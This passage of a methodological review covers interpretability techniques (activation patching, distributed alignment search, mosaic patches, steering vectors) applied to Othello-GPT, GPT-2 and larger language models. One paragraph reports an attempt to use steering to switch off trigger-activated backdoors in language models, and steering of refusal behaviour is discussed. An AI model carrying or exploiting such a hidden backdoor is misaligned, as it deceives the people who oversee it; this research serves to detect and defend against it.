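Roughly, the result holds because a flexible mapping can act as a lookup table and do all the comparing itself. No other input produces the same activations as A A B C, so the mapping can send those activations to "L true, R false". After the patch, the coordinates are "L false, R false", and the inverse mapping can send these to any activations that make the network output "true".

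Flexible mappings still fitted when the experiments dropped the assumption that the network solves the task. On the matching task, they reached over 80% accuracy with a small untrained network. The team also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana", and the high-level variable was the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned this task, but flexible mappings achieved near-perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size.

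The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do this in their definition of a world model, which requires simple functions fixed beforehand. Sutter and colleagues accept restricting the mapping to linear functions if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant properties linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

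A high score cannot justify the choice of variables, because flexible mappings produce high scores. Evidence independent of the score is better, such as the alternating attention heads in Othello-GPT. A control on an untrained network also helps. In the largest Pythia model tested, an eight-layer nonlinear mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while linear mappings improved roughly as the model learned the task. This favours the linear mappings, though not decisively, because they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy and so may have learned part of the task themselves.

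Testing the mapping on new inputs is also useful, because the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that a researcher could learn one that generalises. In the sentence task, accuracy was low when the test used names absent from the mapping's training data. A random split of the same sentences would not have exposed this, because the same names would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

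A linear mapping could miss certain properties, since some networks seem to encode them along curves. When a linear mapping fails, researchers can try a different variable instead of a more flexible mapping. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe for a different variable worked slightly better than a nonlinear probe for the original one, and the linear probe had much less to compute.

### Shape or hue

Two variables can fit all the available data equally well and still differ under intervention. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built such a case from images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were always close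 to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based on hue gave the same labels as one based on shape.

Image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on held-out images. But when the team edited a single digit, for example by recolouring a red 9 green, the outputs disagreed with the shape rule in 26% of cases. Labels based on hue disagree with the shape rule equally often, and the team concluded that the networks had learned the hue rule. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because both rules gave the same label for every one of them. When one digit in ten had a random hue, the error on edited images fell to 3% with enough training data.

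The team then audited 18 networks whose design made the variables easy to locate. A separate part of each network processed each digit and reduced it to one number, which could track shape, hue or a mixture of the two. The team started with a set of candidate models, ran an edit on which they disagreed, discarded the candidates that the result contradicted, and repeated the process. They stopped when no edit within a set limit could make the remaining candidates' predicted output probabilities differ by more than 0.05. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the remaining ones predicted the network's output probability to within 0.05 for every edit within the limit.

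The audit did much worse when all the candidates were wrong. In three of the networks, the choice between left and right used a route that bypassed the pointer's number, so changing that number had no effect. In every candidate, however, the choice depended on that number. The procedure ran only edits for which the candidates' predictions differed, so it rarely tested the error they shared. When the permitted interventions included setting the pointer's number directly, 97% of runs at the larger cost limit ended with a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

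### Questions to settle before intervening

A researcher planning to edit E6 in Othello-GPT should have answers to these questions before running anything:

1. **Which output is the claim about?** It could be the score of E7 in one position or the whole list of moves.
2. **What are the variable's values, and how many ways of setting them will the experiment try?** If two ways of making E6 "mine" affect E7 differently, the variable needs splitting or the claim needs narrowing.
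3. **What else has to change with it?** If the last move flipped E6, the researcher must decide whether to change "just flipped" too.
4. **Which rival variable fits the unedited games equally well?** The network might respond to the order of recent moves instead of the board, so the experiment needs a case in which the two predict different outputs.
5. **Which mappings are allowed, and why?** The reason should be on record before the first accuracy score.
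6. **What would a useless patch score, and what would the same method score on an untrained network?**
7. **What result would count against every candidate?** Some randomly chosen interventions should test predictions on which all the candidates agree.

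## Activation patching: copying a state from another run

Once the variables are fixed, the researcher needs a way to set one of them. In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the same network, so nobody has to work out which numbers would stand for "mine" on E6. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the procedure with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks:

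1. Choose a source and a target that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the source and record the activations of one part of the network.
3. Run the target, but overwrite that part's activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the output.

If the model now continues the sentence about the Colosseum with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activations carried information about the landmark or its location.

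The source and target should be as alike as possible because any prompt sets off many processes at once. Here, both sentences also require the model to recognise English and work out that a place name comes next, so the patch leaves those processes largely unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even with well-matched inputs, the copied value may clash with its new context, or other circuits may do the same job as the patched one.

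### Noise, direction, location and measure

Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers add random noise to the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stops answering "Paris". They then copy the undamaged activations back, one part at a time, to see which restore the answer. This is convenient for finding where a network keeps information, but the noise doesn't represent another landmark, and it can put the network into a state that no text produces. A source prompt sets the variable to a definite value, so researchers can use the hypothesis to predict the new output. For example, a patch that sets E6 to "mine" in Othello-GPT should make E7 illegal, while adding noise to the activations for E6 could show only that the model's moves get worse.

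Copying an intact state into a damaged run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a damaged state into an intact run tests whether the behaviour depends on the intact state. If a network keeps two copies of the board and can use either, restoring one copy brings the behaviour back, but damaging one has no effect. If it needs both copies, damaging one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

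A patch can cover anything from a single attention head to the whole residual stream. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes patches to selected attention heads at selected tokens, with two controls. The first uses a source prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, to measure how much of the effect doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the suspected circuit. The main patch's effect is attributed to the circuit only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

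Patching a single layer helps show where the network uses the information, but later layers can restore the original state. Patching every layer at a token prevents this at that token, but doesn't show which layer mattered.

How to measure the output is less obvious than it sounds. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their patches were meant to make the model choose "John". Let D be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Their main measure was

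1 − D after the patch / D before the patch.

A value of 0% means no change, and a value above 100% means the preference has reversed on average. A patch that only erased the information, leaving the two names tied, would score 100%, so a high value below 100% is not evidence that the patch set the variable to its other value.

The alternative is interchange accuracy, the share of patches that flip the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, prefer it because a ratio can be high even when the output has barely changed. For example, lowering the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50%. But accuracy can miss a component's contribution. In GPT-2 Small, D averages about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Patching one component that removes half of D flips few answers, but patching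 three such components together would flip many. It seems best to report both measures.

### Patching a direction

A property may be spread over many neurons, each of which also encodes other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. It has two neurons:

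h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the target has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1. Changing p to 1 should make the output "true". Copying h₁ from the source raises it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 1.54 and the output stays "false". The network does encode p, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. Patching along this direction gives the state (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

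For a direction a of length 1, the patch is

h_patched = h_target + (a · h_source − a · h_target) a.

Patching a single direction, a, replaces the target's value along a with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. Patching several directions works like the coordinate swap in the previous section, with a rotation as the mapping. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes another set of coordinates, which holds activity irrelevant to the variables and which the patch leaves unchanged.

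Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions by optimisation. The researcher freezes the network, patches many pairs of inputs, and adjusts a until the outputs match the predictions of the high-level model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for a single direction. In slightly more general notation, it is

loss(a) = −Σ log P(predicted answer | target patched along a),

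summed over the training pairs. Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to choose how many directions to patch, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

DAS can find structure that patching neurons misses. Geiger and colleagues tested it on the matching task from the previous section, which compares two pairs of items. In a small network trained on the task, DAS reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

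However, the loss depends only on the output, not on whether the network uses direction a on ordinary inputs, so any direction that produces the predicted answer when patched will lower it. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It found nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, which gave it many more random mechanisms to search through.

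A subspace can also score perfectly without encoding the variable it seems to encode. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that scored 100% and seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that subspace and could split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model had stored the words there and not the relation between them. On the matching task, the same check failed to split "these two items are equal" into the identities of the items, which is much better evidence that the network represents equality.

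### A patch that works through a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction can pass this kind of test even if the network never uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first differs between the source and the target but has no effect on later layers. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 in both runs. They call the second a dormant pathway because it is inactive on natural inputs.

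Let the target's state be (1, 0) and the source's be (−1, 0). Copying the first activation changes something that no later layer reads, and copying the second replaces 0 with 0. Copying the whole state also does nothing. Now patch along the diagonal a = (1, 1)/√2. The target's value along a is 1/√2 and the source's is −1/√2, so the patched state is

(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The second activation is now −1, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference between the runs in the first activation to change the second, which can affect the output. This makes the edit a fat-handed change to the property that distinguishes the two runs.

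DAS's optimization can favor such diagonals, and transformers have many dimensions that can contribute to them. MLP layers, which sit between attention layers, expand the residual stream into a longer list of activations and then compress the result. In GPT-2 Small, they compress 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer list have no effect on the layer's output.

The team tested this on the sentences about Mary and John, where the model needs to know whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write this information to the residual stream, heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. The team used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it:

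| What the patch replaced | Score difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

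Patching the MLP direction had a large effect on the scores, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. The direction worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so DAS had not simply overfitted to the training sentences. When the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the original effect probably didn't come from anything the MLP had learned.

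The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It was also similar to a direction the team found without DAS, by calculating which change in the stream would most shift the reading heads' attention between the two names. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The residual stream is a safer place to patch because everything earlier layers computed for that token passes through it, whereas an MLP's input can bypass the MLP.

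### The reply

Wu and colleagues, who include most of the inventors of DAS, agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". In their view, a patch that works through a dormant direction reveals a fact about the network. They also object to testing a direction by removing its disconnected part, because a good direction can fail that test.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₃ carries the signal. The dormant route is the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along that diagonal changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output as patching h₃. But Wu and colleagues calculate that h₃ itself fails the test. After they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output,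 the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining piece of the direction at its shortened length. If one rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch gives 5 again for both h₃ and the diagonal. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion. The test then passes both directions, so it can't distinguish them. The objection therefore needs correcting, but the toy network still shows that the test is unreliable on its own. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden activations gives the diagonal the role of h₃. They argue that in a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from components that seem to do different jobs, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

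Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the size of the effect. They interpret flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they got about the same result in their own run, compared with 70% in the residual stream. A researcher who judged patches by interchange accuracy would not have concluded that the MLP direction was a representation.

A second experiment produced much stronger effects. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, place one landmark in another's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. A direction that always returns the source's answer would do equally well, and many such directions may exist.

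So the patch that generalised was weak, and the strong patches weren't tested for generalisation, which leaves it unclear how often a dormant route would mislead a careful researcher. Dormant routes are still a problem for tests of world models, because those tests are meant to show what the network uses when it processes real inputs, and a dormant route shows only what could affect the output if something activated it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the information and normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because their argument predicts directions that affect the output when patched in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation.

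Comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state is an easy check, but the result needs interpretation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). This suggests that optimisation can exaggerate the influence of a direction that the network really does use. Measuring the size of the edit wouldn't reveal the exaggeration, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the source and target states.

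### The mosaic experiments

A better defence is to choose a patch for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) did this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave models short descriptions of relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol," and then asked about those relationships. They tested 11 models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters in 14 settings, including family trees, comparisons of age and height, and gene networks. Each experiment had 50 trials with newly drawn names. Models above roughly 10 billion parameters could usually infer unstated relationships, such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother.

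The team wanted to know how a model stores "Alice has daughter Beth". One hypothesis is that it tags each name with facts about that person, so the activations for "Beth" would include something like "has mother Alice". This tag would have to be at "Beth" because the model hasn't processed the whole relationship before that word. The other hypothesis is that the model represents the family's structure without names and attaches each name to a role in it.

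To decide between them, the researchers recorded a target run on the sentences about Alice, Beth and Carol and a source run on "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They call the activations for one token across all layers a row. They replaced the target run's row for the first "Beth" with the source run's row for the first "Eve", creating a mosaic of the two runs. Then they asked the model questions, holding the mosaic fixed while the model processed each question normally.

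When the model is asked "Who is Eve's mother?", it should answer "Daisy" if Eve's row contains the tag "has mother Daisy", and "Alice" if the row mainly supplies a name for Beth's role. The models' answers fitted the second prediction. Gemma 3 27B, one of the larger models, answered "Alice" and gave "Daisy" almost no more probability than it did without the patch.

This alone does not show that the model represents the whole family. Several accounts predict "Alice", so the team also asked about Eve's daughter:

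| What the model might store | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| A tag on each name | Daisy | nobody |
| Names attached to positions in the text | Alice | nobody |
| Names attached to two separate mother–daughter pairs | Alice | nobody |
| Names attached to roles in one three-person family | Alice | Carol |
| **The models' answers** | **Alice** | **Carol** |

The second "Beth" was still there, so the patched text in effect read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol." A model that used only word order would have had no basis for connecting Eve with Carol. The models also treated Alice as Carol's grandmother. When asked for Alice's daughter, Gemma 3 27B split its answer between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names were attached to the same role. Results were similar in every setting for the models that could do the task.

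A change in the model's answers alone would be consistent with all four accounts, and also with the patch having damaged the model. The answer "Eve's mother is Alice" is far more informative because it is false in both texts. Eve appears only in the source and Alice only in the target, so the patch could not have produced this answer by copying it from either run.

A further test asked whether names and roles simply add up:

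row ≈ (part for the name) + (part for the role).

If so, subtracting a name's row in one role from its row in another should cancel the name and leave only the change of role. The team recorded "Daisy" as the oldest of three women in one text and as the youngest in another, and subtracted the first row from the second. They added the result to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's. In most settings and models, the model then answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places. Daisy does not appear in the target text, so whatever the difference encodes must apply to other people too.

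The researchers used another patch to test whether a model works out the link between Alice and Carol as it reads and stores it with Carol, or waits until someone asks. They took the end of the text, including Carol's row, from a source in which Alice was Beth's daughter instead of her mother. If the model had stored the link in advance, it should have answered according to the source. The answers mostly followed the target, which suggests that models usually combine the relationships when they get the question. But when the team exchanged the source and target texts, Gemma 3 27B followed the source on some questions and the target on others, even though the patched state was the same. It may keep both kinds of information, and the team doesn't know what determines which one it uses.

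### Implanted false memories

The last experiments edited what later tokens retrieve from the text. For each token, attention computes keys, which determine when later tokens retrieve from it, and values, which are the information they retrieve. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that attaches names to roles would have to use Beth's name to find her role, then find the mother's role, then retrieve the name attached to it. Names should therefore matter in the keys early on and in the values later.

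Qin and colleagues erased names by replacing keys or values with their averages over 100 sets of names. The models still answered correctly when information about names survived only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but failed when it survived only in the values of the earlier layers and the keys of the later ones. In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to keep performance largely intact.

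The team then replaced the values that linked Alice's role to her name with the corresponding ones for Daisy. The models still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but now said that Beth's mother was Daisy, which contradicts the first answer. Ordinary damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific contradiction, and the hypothesis had predicted it because the two questions retrieve different names. The selected keys and values were sufficient for correct answers but not necessary, since at some stages of the search the discarded ones could also support them.

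### Patching and Woodward's conditions

Patching easily meets some of Woodward's conditions. Replacing the whole vector acts as a switch at the patched location, and holding every layer fixed, as in the mosaics, stops later layers from restoring the old value there. Control requires the source and target to differ in the variable and the patched activations to encode it. For independence, the researcher should avoid, for example, taking all the sources with E6 as "mine" from late in the game.

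Another advantage is that the network itself produced the copied values while processing a real input, so researchers don't have to guess how strong a signal for "mine" should be. This advantage applies fully only to the copied values, because combining them with the rest of the target may create a state that no input produces. A patch along a single direction can even create values that occurred in neither run, as the diagonal did.

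Of the conditions for a valid intervention, patching most often breaks the ban on side routes. Copying a whole vector carries over everything the source encodes, not just E6. Patching only a few directions carries over less but risks activating a dormant route. The mosaic experiments copied whole rows and still got a clear answer because they used the extra content as part of the test. If Eve's row had carried a tag naming her mother, the tag would have pointed to Daisy.

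The same approach would work in Othello-GPT. In the earlier example, E7 is legal in the target only because of the opponent's disc on E6. The researcher could choose a source where E6 is "mine" but E7 is legal along another line, with an opponent's disc on F7 and the player's own on G7. If the patch changes only E6, E7 should become illegal in the target. If it also copies F7 and G7, or just copies the source's answer, E7 should stay legal.

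## Steering: adding a direction to a state

To set E6 to "mine" by patching, a researcher has to find a source game with the right disc on E6 and deal with everything else that game brings along. Steering needs no source game, because the researcher instead adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the network's state h:

h_new = h + αv.

Adding a direction to a state makes it easy to try a change in any position, but the researcher has to justify both the direction and how much of it to add.

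### Choosing the vector, strength, layers and controls

The vector can be a probe's weights for "mine" on E6. For behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, the standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), as Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. The researcher collects N pairs of texts, of which one shows the behaviour and the other does not, and averages the differences between their activations:

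v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

Researchers can also optimise v until the output changes as desired. This almost guarantees an effect, so the effect is weaker evidence of what v represents.

The researcher must choose how strongly to add the vector. Too low a strength may do nothing and too high a strength may damage the output, so Azizi and colleagues tried ten strengths between 0.25 and 5. The researcher must also decide whether to add the vector at one layer or several, since later layers may undo a change made at only one.

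Adding any large enough vector to a state changes the output, so a steering test needs control vectors of the same length. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. They built one vector from six questions that Anthropic had used in probes for such models, and it worked no better than random directions. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

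Random vectors are a fairly lenient control because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of what the network encodes. A vector built by the same method for a different property, or for a different part of the network, is a stricter control.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues had only nonlinear probes, which don't supply a fixed direction for "white on E6". They instead moved the activations x in small steps, each in the direction that brought the probe's report closer to an edited board B′:

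x_new = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's report is from B′. Each step is a small steering edit whose direction depends on the current state. The whole experiment went as follows:

1. Give the network part of a game and let it compute up to a chosen layer.
2. Adjust the last token's activations until the probe reports a different colour on one square, such as E6.
3. Run the next layer and make the same adjustment to its result.
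4. Continue through the last layer and read off the predicted moves.

If the edited board had N legal moves, the team took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. They did this for 1,000 boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* repeated the test with linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". These do supply fixed directions, so that team simply added the right one at every layer. They ran 1,000 cases and also tried erasing discs:

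| Change to the board | Method | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc, reachable board | gradient steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Recolour a disc, unreachable board | gradient steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Recolour a disc | added direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | gradient steps | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | added direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

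An edit that had no effect would score the same as the figures without the edit. Those figures are low because changing one square changes the legality of only a few moves. Every illegal move among the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors means that the network made a mistake in at most 6% of positions.

The two methods have similar error rates, but the fixed directions are better evidence. Gradient descent tailors the edit to each state, so it could produce the desired probe output by exploiting a peculiarity of that state. A fixed direction has to work for the same square in every game. Fixed directions also worked late in the game, averaging 0.112 errors across 1,000 endgame positions.

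Erasing a disc is an especially demanding test because no Othello move removes a disc, and the network's input still lists the move that placed it. If the empty square is now a legal move, the network has to predict a move already in the list, and no training game repeats a move. Even so, at most 1% of positions had an error.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time and recorded how each edit changed the probability of the network's top move. In the copy trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move flipped several discs in a line, only the one next to the move mattered, which is consistent with the rules. For example, if E4 holds the player's own disc and E5 and E6 hold the opponent's, playing on E7 flips both. Changing E6 to "mine" makes E7 illegal, but changing E5 does not, because E6 is still sandwiched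 between E5 and E7. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered as well, which makes sense for a network that predicts strategic moves.

An edit to one square could also have disturbed the others. The team tried penalising such changes, but this didn't clearly help. Average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with the penalty, depending on its weight, compared with 0.22 without it. Either the side effects rarely mattered or the penalty interfered with the intended change.

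### Boards that no game can reach

After the first move of any Othello game, the board holds four black discs and one white one. Recolouring one of the black discs produces a board that cannot occur in any game. Every list of legal moves leads to a reachable board, so an environment edit cannot test the network on this one, and only a change to the network's internal state can.

Unreachable boards help rule out a rival explanation. When the edited board is reachable, the edit may have turned the activations into those of another real game, and the network may have learned which moves tend to follow in that game without using a board. No real game leads to an unreachable board, but the network still predicted the moves that the rules allow, and it made fewer errors than on reachable boards.

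Li and colleagues describe the unreachable boards as far from anything in the training data. This seems a little overstated, since each edit changes only one square. Legality depends on straight lines of discs, and most lines on such a board also occur in real games. The result is good evidence that the network applies the rules to the encoded discs, but it doesn't show that the network represents the board as a whole. An impossible board may also trigger processing that ordinary games never trigger, so the reachable boards are still needed.

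### Why the edits cover several layers

In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 at the fifth layer, but by the next layer the probe's output had returned to the old colour. Attention had brought back information from earlier moves, whose activations the edit had not changed. When the team repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped restoring the old colour.

Editing the last five of the eight layers worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet encode the board reliably, while starting much later changed the encoded board but left too few layers to compute new moves from it.

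The Othello edits changed only the last token's activations, at several layers. This doesn't fit neatly with the definition of a world model in the first section, which splits the network at a single point. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that the natural split of a transformer is across the activations of all the tokens at one layer. They therefore treat the procedure as a series of interventions, each on a different split of the network. They point out that editing just one layer also had some effect, and they compare the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. They think a future method might get a strong effect by editing all the tokens at one layer.

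This is a reasonable account, but it limits what the experiment can show. Editing five layers together gives evidence that the network uses a board encoded across those layers, but it doesn't show which layer's version mattered. Adding a vector at every layer can also make the total push larger than α suggests. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so eight additions can produce a push up to eight times as large if the directions are similar and no layer removes them.

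Edits to the last layers could also change the output by raising or lowering move scores directly, rather than by changing the encoded board from which the network computes them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* provides some evidence against this. For each of 50 games, the researchers took two possible next moves, A and B. They edited the activations after B, at a single layer, to encode the board after A, then checked whether the predictions resembled those for A. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect at the last two layers, even though linear probes could read the board almost perfectly there, so late edits do not seem to change the move scores directly.

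The same study found that a one-layer network encodes the board linearly and plays legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing the encoded board influenced moves only in a four-layer network, not in the one-layer network. The one-layer result is less surprising given that the network converts the activations after its only layer straight into move scores, with no later layer to apply the rules. Still, it is a good example of a probe reading a board that the network does not use.

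### Steering with another game's probe

A probe's direction may not be the network's own direction for that square, even when it steers well. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give a reason for this caution in *MetaOthello*, where they trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and games with different rules. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a sandwiched line. In another, DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and sandwiched discs disappear instead of changing colour.

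The team trained separate linear probes for each game and used one game's probe to steer play in another, adding its directions at all eight layers. This worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe. That is unsurprising for Othello and NoMidFlip, whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers, but the similarity for Othello and DelFlank was only about 0.67.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network uses a shared board representation for both games. Their result also means that a vector can steer well without closely matching the vector that best reads the square. At a similarity of 0.67, about two thirds of the push still goes along the other probe's direction, which may be enough when a large α is used at every layer. They used a strength of 5, which they had not fully optimised, and they acknowledge that steering all the layers may be too strong.

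Another of their experiments, which steered the network's choice between two sets of rules, had better controls. Some lists of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so a next move may be legal in only one of the games. Without steering, moves legal only in Othello received 0.48 of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. The team identified three components in the fourth and fifth layers that seemed to carry information about which game was being played, learned steering directions for them on one set of move lists, and tested the directions on another. Steering toward Othello raised its share to 0.68, and steering toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. As a control, the team learned a direction in the same way for the next most important attention head in the fifth layer, and steering that head did not change the share.

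### What a successful edit shows

Successful steering shows that adding the vector is enough to change the output, but not that the network controls the output this way when nobody intervenes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) optimised a single vector that steers language models toward four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. If a direction stood for one concept, a stronger push should produce more of that concept, and the sum of two vectors should produce both concepts.

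The Othello experiments are less open to this objection. Hewitt chose his vectors for their effect on the output, while the Othello probes were trained only to read the board. Their directions could therefore have failed to change the moves correctly, but they succeeded. MetaOthello still leaves it uncertain exactly which directions the network reads.

To conclude that the network uses the direction unaided, a researcher needs to know that the direction varies enough in ordinary games to matter. For E6, the natural gap along v is

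gap = average of v · h when E6 is "mine" − average of v · h when E6 is "yours".

Adding αv to the state h at one layer changes v · h by α|v|². Setting α = gap/|v|², where gap is the typical difference in v · h between "mine" and "yours", makes the change as large as that difference. If the score of E7 falls only when the push is ten times larger, the difference may be too small to affect the network's moves in real games.

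Removing the information is another good way to test whether the network uses it. Chawla and colleagues switched off the three components they had steered, and the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The total probability of legal moves fell much less in relative terms, from 0.999 to 0.964. The damage was mostly to predictions that depended on which game was being played, so the network was using these components even without steering.

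### When steering pushes the wrong way

Steering can work on average but still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested CAA on the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

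Two properties of the activations used to build the vector predicted how well it would work. One was agreement, measured as the average cosine similarity between v and the difference for each pair of texts. The other was how well v separated the activations with and without the behaviour:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2),

where the means and variances are those of the activations' positions along v. If the pairs differ in many different directions, their average describes few of them well. The old labels in Othello would have this problem, because the difference between black and white reverses every turn and the average nearly cancels out.

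Changing how the training texts were written did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven formats, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly best. Braun suspects that some behaviours are not encoded along a single direction. The evidence is correlational, but both measures are useful because a researcher can compute them before steering.

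Azizi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how sensitive the model is to small changes in the vector. Let L be −log P(target word), where the target word is one that would begin the desired response. They estimated the matrix of second derivatives

H = ∂²L/∂v²,

and called the directions of greatest curvature "sharp". A tiny change along a sharp direction can greatly affect the output, and the effect varies from one input to the next. Only 1 to 5% of a typical CAA vector's squared length lies along the 15 sharpest directions.

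The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four behaviours, with steering at three layers for each, for a total of 36 conditions. Steering along only the sharp part of the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Random vectors also reversed the behaviour on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions. A rate of 53% is therefore unremarkable, but the 100% rate for refusals in Llama 3.1 is harder to dismiss.

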